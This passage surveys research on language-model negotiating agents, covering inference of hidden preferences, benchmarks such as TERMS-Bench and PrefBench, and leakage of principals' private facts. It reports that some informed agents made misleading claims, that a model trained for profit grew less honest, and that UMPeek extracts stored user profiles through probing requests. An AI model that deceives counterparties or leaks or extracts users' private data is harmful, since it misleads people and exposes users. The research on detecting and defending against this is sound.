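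Cosentino and colleagues then looked for where the advantage was lost. They had a language model read each agent's written reasoning and list the agent's beliefs about the other side, such as "wants a lower price". A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important preferences and got the direction right. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers' rose more slowly. This mostly shows that the informed agents took note of the list in their prompt. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence of inference.

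Two further measures describe each change in an agent's offer:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

own gain = (1/K) × Σ sign(w) × Δ

Δ is the change in a term, as a share of its range. In the first formula, d is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent believes the other side prefers. The second formula covers the K terms that matter most to the agent, and w is the agent's own weight for each. Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants early delivery and brings the date forward by 0.3 of its range, a concession of 0.3. If the seller's top two priorities are price and trade-in value, and it also raises the price by 0.2 of its range but leaves the trade-in value unchanged, its own gain is (0.2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.1.

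An agent that trades well should usually get something for its concessions. In the experiment, when an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative, and it was lowest for whichever side was informed. This measure is somewhat harsh because the two sides always want opposite things on price. A seller who cuts the price is counted as making both a concession and a loss, even if the buyer gives something in return two turns later.

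The final contracts are stronger evidence. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the interior or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a higher price in return. Their average price differed by less than $1,000 from the average when the buyer gave way.

The opening price seems to have influenced the final price more than either side's priorities did. In 123 sales of the same type of car, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, which was only weakly related to the weights the two sides gave to price. A buyer who cares little about price should be willing to pay more in exchange for better terms elsewhere, so that relationship would have been stronger if the agents had made concessions according to their priorities.

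In a second experiment, both agents had to complete a template before every offer, naming something to give up, something to demand in return and the resulting package. With the template, failed negotiations among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%, and utility changed little. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was sensible alone, but the seller's reversed the concession the buyer had asked for. Since both sides used the template, the experiment does not show whether one agent would benefit from using it against an opponent that did not.

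Information did make the deals more efficient. A contract is *Pareto efficient* if no other contract would make one side better off without hurting the other. Without the template, informing both sides reduced the average distance from the nearest efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053, but the seller got none of the benefit.

### Knowing the other side's price limit

An agent that knows its counterparty's priorities still has to work out what to trade for what. A counterparty's reservation price is simpler to use. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) told one side, both sides or neither the other's reservation price in negotiations over groceries and household goods, where a worthwhile deal always existed. An uninformed agent knew only the range in which the other side's reservation price fell. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named prices at the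 same time, each with a message. They traded at the midpoint of their two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's.

Each model bargained against a copy of itself, with 80 negotiations per condition. In all five models, the uninformed side got more than half of the surplus.

| Model | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed |
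|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

The offers explain much of this. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. Ignorance may have worked like a commitment, because a buyer who doesn't know that 1.30 is below the seller's cost can keep asking for it, while a seller who knows which prices both sides could accept moves toward them.

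The informed agents tried to mislead. A separate language model rated the honesty of their claims at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents were mildly trusting, but the deception did not get the informed agents a better price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that a small Qwen model got better deals and became less honest when it was trained with rewards for profit.

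Theory generally predicts that the informed side will capture most of the surplus, although the models behind that prediction use somewhat different bargaining rules. In an older experiment, from 2024, Deng and colleagues concluded that the strategic ability of language models "qualitatively matches theoretical predictions". Cosentino and colleagues cite this as evidence that models can exploit an information advantage when they bargain over price alone.

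### A counterparty made of equations

When two language models bargain, a poor result may come from the agent's mistakes or from its opponent's skill. Zhang and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their test, TERMS-Bench, by using a fixed set of equations to determine the counterparty's moves. A language model, GPT-5.2, only puts those moves into words. Because counterparties of the same type always follow the same rules, learning the counterparty's type could not leave an ideal agent worse off.

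The type consists of a reservation price, an urgency κ between 0 and 1, and a stance. The two sides take turns for up to ten rounds. With each new offer, the counterparty moves a fraction λ of the remaining distance to its reservation price:

λ = 0.12 + 0.28κ − r × (agent's latest concession) + s

The stance adjustment, s, is 0.10 for a conciliatory counterparty, 0 for a neutral one and −0.10 for an aggressive one. The coefficient r is also larger for aggressive counterparties, so they exploit an agent that concedes quickly. The price also includes a small random error.

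For example, if the agent has not yet conceded, a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5, a price of 80 and a limit of 40 has a λ of 0.26, so its next price is about 69.6. An aggressive seller with an urgency of 0.86 would make the same move. The agent can tell the two apart only from other evidence, such as what the seller writes or how it reacts to a concession.

That evidence varies across six families of counterparty. Messages from "Candid" and "Expressive" counterparties reflect their stance, while those from "Taciturn" and "Strategic" ones are always neutral in tone. Expressive and Strategic counterparties respond more strongly to the agent's concessions. "Stochastic" ones add noise to both prices and messages, and "Adversarial" ones are mostly aggressive and always apply pressure.

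Each model played 1,800 negotiations, divided equally among the families. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, and in another third, the counterparty was under extra time pressure. Every model faced the same counterparties with the same random draws. The table also includes three simple rules that, with each offer, concede a fixed percentage of the distance to the agent's own limit.

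| Agent | Share of available surplus | Deals when possible | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 0.229 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0.228 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 0.237 |
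| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 0.236 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 0.242 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0.251 |
| Concede 30% | 38.7% | 99.9% | – |
| Concede 10% | 29.0% | 94.5% | – |
| Concede 1% | 27.3% | 92.2% | – |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the models closed nearly every possible deal, so deal rates are a poor measure of how well they bargained. Doubao had the highest deal rate of the 13 models, but its share of the surplus was 17 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6's. The models almost never agreed to a deal when none was worthwhile. Twelve of the 13 got a larger share of the surplus in completed deals as sellers than as buyers, so the accommodating sellers in the car experiment do not reflect a general weakness of language models at selling.

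The belief error is the average error in the models' estimates of reservation price, urgency and stance, which they reported each round. Models with lower errors did not reliably earn more. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but the ninth-largest share, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs and the fifth-largest share.

The estimates of stance were especially poor. An agent that always gave each of the three stances a probability of one-third would have an error of 0.333. Zhang and colleagues report stance errors for ten of the models, ranging from 0.324 to 0.364, and only three models did better than the uninformed guess.

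For every model except possibly GPT-4o-mini, the overall belief error stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds. An ideal reasoner's error would fall on average as evidence accumulated. However, many negotiations end within a few rounds, so the later figures come mostly from harder cases. Comparing early and late beliefs within the same long negotiations would better show whether the models fail to learn.

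### Inference, uncertainty and control

To find out why models earn less than they could, Zhang and colleagues ran some of them under three conditions. In the first, the model played as usual. In the second, it received the exact Bayesian posterior each round, meaning the correct belief given everything that had happened. In the third, it learned the counterparty's true type. The gap between a model's normal earnings and those of a computed reference policy then has three parts:

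- *Inference* is the change in earnings when the correct posterior is supplied.
- *Uncertainty* is the further change when the true type replaces the posterior.
- *Control* is what still separates the model from the reference policy.

If a model earns 11 on its own, 11.5 when given the posterior and 14 when given the true type, and the reference policy earns 15, the gap between the model on its own and the reference policy is 4. Inference accounts for 0.5 of that gap, uncertainty for 2.5 and control for 1.

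| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Giving the models the correct belief closed at most 18% of the gap, and it made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. Learning the type helped the three stronger models much more but hardly helped GPT-4o-mini.

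A separate test with GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini shows which facts were useful. Zhang and colleagues revealed more about the counterparty in steps. These are the shares of surplus when the counterparty sent no messages:

| What the agent knows | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.8% | 20.1% |
| The counterparty's equations | 61.0% | 16.5% |
| Also its family | 60.8% | 14.1% |
| Also its urgency and stance | 63.6% | 14.5% |
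| Also its reservation price | 96.7% | 18.2% |

GPT-5 did gain from information, but four-fifths of its gain came from knowing the counterparty's reservation price. An agent with that figure can offer a price just inside the limit without inferring anything else about the counterparty. GPT-4o-mini failed to do even this although its reported beliefs were almost perfect, which makes it the study's clearest case of a model that had the right information and did not act on it.

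### How much the split explains

The reference policy is the best policy against these particular equations. A human seller might walk away from an offer that the simulated seller would accept, so a model that falls short of the reference may still negotiate well with people. The reference also differs from the equilibrium Liang and Xu used, in which each side responds optimally to the other.

Claude Opus 4.7's control share is negative, which means it beat the reference policy once it knew the type. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to having computed the reference only approximately, by treating prices and types as a limited set of values. The results may also come from how they define the reference policy. It acts on the posterior without knowing the true type, so a model that knows the type has an unfair advantage.

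This also changes what "uncertainty" means, because part of that share is money no agent could earn without being told the answer, and better training could not recover it. It is fairer to compare the reference policy with a model that has the posterior, since both then act on roughly the same knowledge. By that comparison, how the model acts on an uncertain belief accounts for 99% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. However, one of the study's tables describes the optimum as having full information. If that applies here, the original reading of uncertainty is more reasonable, and only the approximation can explain why a model beat the reference.

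The small inference share also has several possible explanations. The models' own beliefs might already be good enough, but their estimates of stance make this unlikely. The correct belief might call for nearly the same offers as a mistaken one. Or the models may be unable to make good use of the posterior, which they received as a short text summary with an average and a range for the reservation price, estimates of urgency, and a probability for each stance. A model might only read these figures, whereas the reference policy uses them to calculate the expected result of each possible offer. Zhang and colleagues did not test a model that passes its belief to such a calculation. The unused payoffs that Sobotka and colleagues found in simpler games suggest this would be worth trying.

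General tactics account for some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues automatically rewrote the strategy advice in GPT-5's prompt. The model's score in 1,800 new negotiations rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the gap to a player with full information. The improved advice is mainly about how far from the limit to open, how slowly to concede and when to accept, and very little of it is about working out the counterparty's type.

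The result for GPT-5 also seems to conflict with that of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose informed agents got less than half of the surplus despite knowing the other side's limit. Differences between the counterparties probably explain this. The counterparty in TERMS-Bench walks away only from offers beyond its limit and becomes more willing to accept as the deadline approaches, so an agent that knows the limit can repeat an offer just inside it at little risk. A language model on the other side can make its own demands and refuse a small gain, so an agent that knows its limit still doesn't know what it will accept.

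### When informative language costs money

Candid and Taciturn counterparties follow the same economic rules and differ only in their messages. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic ones. An ideal agent would do at least as well when the messages reveal the counterparty's stance, but all 13 models did worse. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of surplus for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, and it was statistically clear for nine models.

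Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to models conceding too much after friendly messages and behaving erratically under pressure. Informative messages differ from neutral ones in tone as well as content, so the comparison does not show that knowing the other party's stance is harmful. The models may be reacting to warmth or hostility without inferring anything about the other party's type.

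Removing the counterparty's messages altogether gave a similar result. The share of surplus rose from 67.0% to 70.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 58.8% to 63.0% for Grok 4.20 and from 18.8% to 21.6% for GPT-4o-mini, though only Grok's increase was statistically clear. The strong models closed about as many deals as before but at better prices. In the test that revealed facts in steps, GPT-5 also did slightly better without messages until it knew the reservation price, but GPT-4o-mini generally did slightly worse.

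The loss from informative messages was smaller in a version with real products. Zhang and colleagues took price histories for 831 items sold on Amazon and showed the agents each product's usual price. The loss shrank for all 11 models tested, from 6.3 points to 2.1 for Claude Opus 4.6, and their ranking stayed much the same. A public price is probably a more reliable guide for an agent than the other side's tone.

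### Repeated dealings, newer models and mediators

An agent that meets the same suppliers again could use what it learned about them earlier. In one test on the public leaderboard of *TERMS-Bench*, an agent starts with $100 and buys from a fixed pool of suppliers for 50 periods, carrying forward its earlier estimates of each supplier. Zhang and colleagues report that, on average, five of the seven models ended with $380 to $443, Grok 4.20 with $110, and GPT-4o-mini with $21. They define a "memory premium", the extra money an agent earns because it has this record, but leave it out of these results, so the balances alone do not show that any model profited from remembering a supplier.

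There is less evidence on more recent models. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 in negotiations where the agents had full, coarse or minimal information. In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, an agent's action contradicted its explanation, and a safeguard blocked the trade, so both sides earned nothing. Safeguards blocked 13 such attempts, eight with minimal information, five with coarse information and none with full information. Better information may therefore help agents avoid some errors even when it gives neither side an advantage.

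Models can also negotiate well by human standards and still fall short of a computed optimum. *PieArena* (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had taken a semester of negotiation training. Adding a structured reasoning procedure helped weaker models a lot but the strongest ones much less. This procedure asked agents to reason about the intentions they shared with the other side, which the template in the car experiment did not.

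A model may use information more easily when it does not have to outmanoeuvre anyone. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of people reached an agreement on their own. A language model then interviewed each person in confidence and proposed new terms based on what both had disclosed. Most pairs accepted the proposal, and participants were more satisfied with the final agreement and considered it fairer. The model had to find terms that suited both sides' priorities, but it did not have to decide how much to demand, when to hold firm or what a refusal meant.

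## What an agent gives away about the person it represents

An agent that bargains for someone is also a counterparty with hidden information. The other side can use the agent's words, offers and timing to estimate what the *principal*, the person the agent acts for, would pay or how soon that person needs a deal.

*Direct disclosure* means stating a private fact, such as "my client can spend up to 100". *Disclosure by inference* means behaving in a way that lets others work out an unstated fact, such as making offers that rise toward 100 in ever smaller steps. Some disclosure serves the principal. A buyer's agent has to say what it wants to buy, and it may get delivery by Friday only if it mentions the deadline, but the seller then also learns that the buyer is in a hurry.

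### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without human intervention, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

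One agent, looking for a bicycle for an employee called Rowan, said in its first message that it had "up to $100" to spend. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repair for about $75. Rowan's agent proposed $55, and they settled on $65.

It is hard to tell what this disclosure cost Rowan. Every participant had the same $100, so the budget was probably no secret, but the message also revealed that Rowan might spend all of it on one bike. The seller's agent still asked for less than $100. In another run, a weaker model sold the same bike to Rowan for $38.

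Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

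The experiment can't show whether Opus did better because it read its counterparties better. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. The difference in asking prices could explain much of that gap, and a seller can ask for more without knowing anything about the buyers. Anthropic did not measure what the agents believed about each other, and it notes that Opus may simply have found better opportunities. The market was also not especially competitive, so revealing a budget might cost a buyer more money in other markets.

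### Offers that reveal a budget

An agent's offers can reveal its principal's budget even if the agent never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If each later increase were also 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017. Encrypting the budget would not prevent this inference.

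Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which agents with budgets of $2,000 to $8,000 raised their offers according to a formula. Three machine learning programs, trained on other negotiations of the same kind, then estimated each budget. They came within about $300 of it 82–83% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

As a defence, Rani added random noise to the offers, with the most noise in the early rounds. The programs' accuracy fell to 33–40%, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 97.0% to 90.4%, and talks took about 1.4 times as long. Rani reports slightly higher utility with noise, but the measure is the final price divided by the budget, so its rise from 0.89 to 0.91 means buyers paid more.

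Real agents would probably reveal less than the formula does, because it always reaches the full budget in the last possible round. The programs also used the complete record of each negotiation, including the final price, so their estimates would be more useful in the next negotiation than in the current one. However, the defence may be weaker than it looks, because these programs had learned only from offers without noise.

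In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), seller agents based on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their reservation prices early through their offers, even when they could exchange only numbers.

### Training agents to protect private facts

A program that searches an agent's replies for its principal's budget will miss hints that let a reader work it out. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, therefore measure leakage by what another language model can recover. Their test has four steps:

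1. The agent receives a task, facts it may share and private facts it should protect. Each private fact has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how harmful its disclosure would be.
2. A "blind" opponent, which has not seen the private facts, opens the conversation, and the agent replies.
3. The opponent lists the private facts it can reconstruct from the exchange.
4. A separate model compares this list with the real facts and scores how fully the opponent recovered each one, from 0 to 1.

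With w for a fact's weight and s for its recovery score, leakage is

L = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Suppose an agent looking for a flat has to protect the tenant's budget (weight 3), the end date of the current lease (weight 2) and the tenant's liking for the street (weight 1). If the landlord works out the exact budget and roughly when the lease ends (a score of 0.33), but doesn't learn that the tenant likes the street, leakage is 3.66 ÷ 6, or 61%.

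Huang and colleagues used the same opponent to train three small models. Each model wrote several replies to a message, and training favoured the replies whose reward, U − 0.5L, was above average. U measures how far a reply advances the task without weakening the principal's position. Without U, an agent could earn the highest reward by saying nothing useful.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Task score before | Task score after |
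|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin 8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | – | 65% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | – | 66% | – |

When Huang and colleagues left the opponent's inferences out of the training and checked replies directly against the list of private facts, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher. Prompting was less reliable than training. Instructions to reason about the principal's interests roughly halved Llama's leakage, but made no difference to Marin's and slightly increased Claude Opus 4.8's.

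The trained models still leaked information at times, typically by supporting a reasonable request with a private fact nobody had asked for.

An agent might also protect its principal by lying. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after training. This is encouraging because a small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to earn profit became less honest. The test leaves out facts that a principal must disclose, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application, so it does not show whether a trained agent would still volunteer them.

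The leakage figures probably understate how much a determined opponent could learn. Each is an average over four attempts to read the same reply, and pooling the four attempts recovered 26–39% more facts than any one of them. The test also scores each reply separately, so it misses what an opponent could infer by combining several. Because another model assigns the task score, the results don't show that principals would get better prices.

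### Informing an ally but not an outsider

An agent sometimes has to convey a fact to one reader while hiding it from another, for example when a colleague and a supplier are on the same email thread. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests this with a simplified version of The Chameleon, the word game that Sobotka and colleagues used. The model sees up to 12 words from one category, learns which one is secret, and writes a hint of one to five words.

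Two simulated readers judge the hint. An ally, who knows the secret word, has to pick the hint out from five decoys written without knowledge of it. An outsider has to guess the secret word from the hint. Avsian and Heck rescale both results so that 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect. With both expressed as fractions, the score for each hint is

ally's result × (1 − outsider's result)

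If the secret word is "hat", "rabbit" is a good hint because it makes sense to someone who knows the word but doesn't clearly point anyone else to it. If the word is "dog", the hint "fetch" gives it away.

| Source of the hint | Ally's result | Outsider's result | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
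| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Synonym of the category's name | 31 | 8 | 28 |

Most of the models wrote clear hints that outsiders could also understand. Three of the four in the table scored lower than a simple rule that gives a synonym of the category's name.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. Avsian and Heck collected three human hints for each word and counted only the best. They also told the models to hint strongly and to think about what "uniquely characterizes the secret", but warned people against naming the most distinctive feature if it would make the word easy to guess. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the models' ability.

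Three models made a second attempt at the hint, and for two of them the new hint leaked less but was also less useful. Gemma's second hint, based on its first, lowered the outsider's result from 59 to 26 and the ally's from 92 to 63, and the average score rose to 41. With GPT-5.4, both results rose, the outsider's from 50 to 68 and the ally's from 63 to 85. A price negotiation is harder in one respect, because the party the agent needs to inform is also the one that might exploit the information.

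### Recovering a user's profile

Many assistants keep a profile of their user, built from past conversations, and use it to make decisions. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a service provider or other outsider who deals with such an assistant can reconstruct the profile. The outsider can send only ordinary requests and cannot ask about the profile.

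The UMPeek method starts with a choice that the user's request left open. Suppose someone asks the agent to suggest a restaurant without mentioning diet, and it suggests only vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or those restaurants may just be good. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then changes the task, for instance to arranging catering. Another vegetarian choice supports the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian, while a meat-heavy menu contradicts it. UMPeek drops any hypothesis that the agent's later choices contradict.

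Li and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the outsider's claims that are correct with the share of the profile those claims cover. If a profile contains four facts and the outsider makes five claims, three of them correct, F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5), or 0.67. With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619 on average across four benchmarks and three memory systems, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven earlier methods.

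Almost none of this information was in the agent's first reply. On a subset of the tests, the text of that reply alone gave an F1 score of 0.003. A fixed list of about 15 follow-up requests raised the score to 0.281, and choosing a similar number of requests based on earlier answers raised it to 0.651. As in BED-LLM's games of 20 Questions, much of the gain came from choosing questions that distinguished between the remaining explanations.

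The method also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with an average F1 of 0.500 using at most three requests. The test used invented users and only 20 facts per service, all of which the service was confirmed to have stored, so it does not measure how much of a real user's profile an outsider could recover.

Defences that screened each reply separately did not work very well. After 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much as it did without a defence in one case and 90% in the other. A stronger defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced F1 to 0.187, but the agent also became worse at its tasks, because a choice that suits the person, such as a vegetarian recommendation for a vegetarian, can also reveal their preferences.

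A seller who meets an agent once has little chance to run such tests, but a large shop or booking platform that deals with the same agent every week has many chances. It can also vary the circumstances, which helps it distinguish between explanations that fit any single choice equally well.

### When silence costs a deal

Agents that reveal nothing may miss deals that would have helped both sides. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* explains that negotiators keep quiet anyway because both sides share the gains from disclosure, while the risk of exploitation falls only on the side that discloses.

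*Who Should Know What?* measured both effects by giving pairs of agents different amounts of information. In one game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item, and a price worthwhile to both always existed. Some pairs learned only that such a price existed, which, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, negotiators normally have to discover for themselves. Other pairs learned each other's exact price limits.

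When two copies of GPT-5.1 could exchange four messages, learning the exact limits raised their agreement rate from 70% to 93%. But the deals became much less even, with their average score falling from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is an equal split. If all deals in each condition had the same split, those scores would correspond to about 70–30 and 94–6. Counting failed talks as zero, the side with the smaller share would then earn an average of 21% of the surplus without the exact limits and only 6% with them, despite the higher agreement rate.

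An agent lost the most from having its limit known when it could not make a counteroffer. When the buyer made a single offer that the seller could only accept or refuse, GPT-5.1 sellers kept 27% of the surplus in completed deals if the limits were private and 0.4% if both sides knew them. With six messages, knowing the exact limits improved the combined measure of agreement and evenness for seven of the ten models. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, both sides could keep naming prices for up to six rounds, which may help explain why the informed agents did not profit from knowing the other side's limit.

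An agent may be able to reveal what its principal wants without revealing how much the principal values it. In a second game, agents exchanged two kinds of goods. Copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the possible joint gains when each knew only which good the other preferred, and 91% when they knew exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values, achieving 86% compared with 72%. With ten kinds of goods, beneficial trades were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, buyers got better terms in completed deals when the seller knew their priorities.

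These experiments gave agents true information about each other. But when an agent describes its own principal's preferences, the other party may not believe it, especially if the agent would gain by misstating them.

Timing can also make disclosure safer. A buyer with an urgent deadline has good reason to hide it while the price is still being negotiated, but much less once the price is settled. The language model that mediated in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* therefore interviewed people only after they had agreed on the sale of a web domain. Its revised deal took effect only if both sides accepted, which happened in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and mostly added terms about payment, timing and the transfer of the domain, which few pairs had included.

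Participants reported how satisfied they were, but the experiment did not measure what the extra terms were worth to them. The pairs in the comparison group were not interviewed, so some of the higher satisfaction may have come from the attention participants received in the interview. If the same two parties bargain again, a deadline that one revealed after the first sale could affect the price of the second.

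## How benchmarks keep hidden variables hidden

A test of whether an agent can work out a buyer's price limit is not valid if the agent can read the limit directly. In a simulated sale, the limit is stored as a number, often in the same program that writes the agent's instructions. The designer of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, therefore has to draw an *information boundary* between what the tested model may access and what only the simulator and the evaluator can access.

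A typical boundary has four parts:

- *Separate storage.* The program keeps the hidden variables apart from the record it uses to write prompts.
- *A prompt built from permitted fields.* The program copies a fixed list of fields into the prompt. The alternative is to copy everything and delete what is secret, which fails as soon as someone adds a secret field and forgets to delete it.
- *Restricted actions.* The model can make only certain moves, such as naming a price or walking away, and only a limited number of them. A seller who could try prices without consequences would need at most 16 tries to find a limit between $0 and $60,000 to the nearest dollar, by halving the range each time.
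- *An evaluator that sees everything.* A sale at 70 is a good result for the seller if the buyer's limit was 72 and a poor one if it was 100, so the evaluator needs to know the limit.

A boundary can also hide too much. If a hidden variable affects nothing the agent can observe, the variable is not identifiable, and even an ideal agent can only guess its value.

### One episode of PrefBench

*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) draws this kind of boundary in a test where a language model sells optional extras for a Mercedes-Benz sedan to a simulated buyer. The simulator picks one option in each of 11 categories, such as wheels, upholstery and headlamps, and the two sides negotiate one price for the whole bundle, which does not include the car. The bundle costs the seller half its list price, and the seller's profit is the agreed price minus that cost, or zero if there is no deal.

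| What the seller sees | What only the simulator and evaluator know |
|---|---|
| The buyer's age band, income band, household, car ownership and main use of the car | The buyer's willingness to pay, and the reservation-price level and price sensitivity behind it |
| The options, their list price, the seller's cost and a score for appearance | How much the buyer cares about safety, comfort, performance, technology and looks |
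| The round, the turns left, and the latest offer, reply and counter-offer | The buyer's patience, readiness to walk away and toughness in counter-offers |

In each round, the simulator calculates what the buyer would pay:

willingness to pay = baseline + value of the options + value of their looks + value of brand and technology − fatigue + noise

The baseline comes from the buyer's hidden reservation-price level and price sensitivity. The value of the options depends on their list price and how well they match the buyer's tastes. Fatigue lowers the total as the talks go on, but the result is never below $1,000. Patience here affects how quickly the buyer tires and how readily they walk away, so it is not a discount factor.

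Suppose the bundle includes metallic paint, 19-inch wheels, leather seats and a seating package. Its list price is $14,990, and it costs the seller $7,495. The buyer is between 36 and 50, has a family and earns $100,000–180,000. The seller sees all this but doesn't know that the buyer would pay $25,000 in the first round.

If the seller asks for the list price, the buyer accepts at once. The seller earns $7,495 and never learns that the buyer would have paid about $10,000 more. If the seller asks for $30,000, which is $5,000 too high, the buyer may walk away, with a probability that depends on the size of the gap and on hidden traits. Otherwise the buyer refuses or makes a counter-offer, say $21,000.

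For the second round, the program writes a new prompt with an updated summary, which includes the seller's last offer of $30,000 and the buyer's reply of $21,000. If the seller now asks for $24,000 and the buyer would still pay that much, the seller earns $16,505. The talks can last up to five rounds.

The fresh summary makes the boundary easy to inspect because every prompt has the same few fields, but it also leaves out evidence that the seller is entitled to use. In round 4, the prompt includes the offer and reply from round 3 but not those from rounds 1 and 2, so the model can't infer whether the buyer has been conceding quickly or slowly.

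The simulated buyer is also simpler than a real one because it accepts any price up to its current willingness to pay, even if waiting would bring a lower price. A refusal therefore always means that the price was too high in that round, and the seller never has to consider whether the buyer is waiting for a lower price.

### Results for 7,500 buyers

Lei tested three language models and two simple programs on the same 7,500 episodes. One program usually names a random price between about $3,800 and $60,000. The other follows a concession rule, opening at about 2.2 times the bundle's list price and coming down in equal steps toward 1.1 times.

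| Seller | Deals | Average profit | Profit per deal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 | 1.03 |
| Random prices | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 | 1.00 |

The language models almost never reached a second round. Kimi finished every episode in the first round, Qwen all but 11, and DeepSeek all but 92. The best model earned less than half as much as the concession rule, and its small lead over random prices may be due to chance. Lei concludes that a model can follow the rules of a negotiation and close nearly every deal but still price badly. Lei does not claim that language models are poor at pricing in general.

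A seller who always charged the list price would earn half of it, or about $6,850 per deal if every option is equally likely. DeepSeek earned almost exactly that, which suggests it simply charged the list price. By the same calculation, Qwen charged about 94% of the list price on average and Kimi about 83%.

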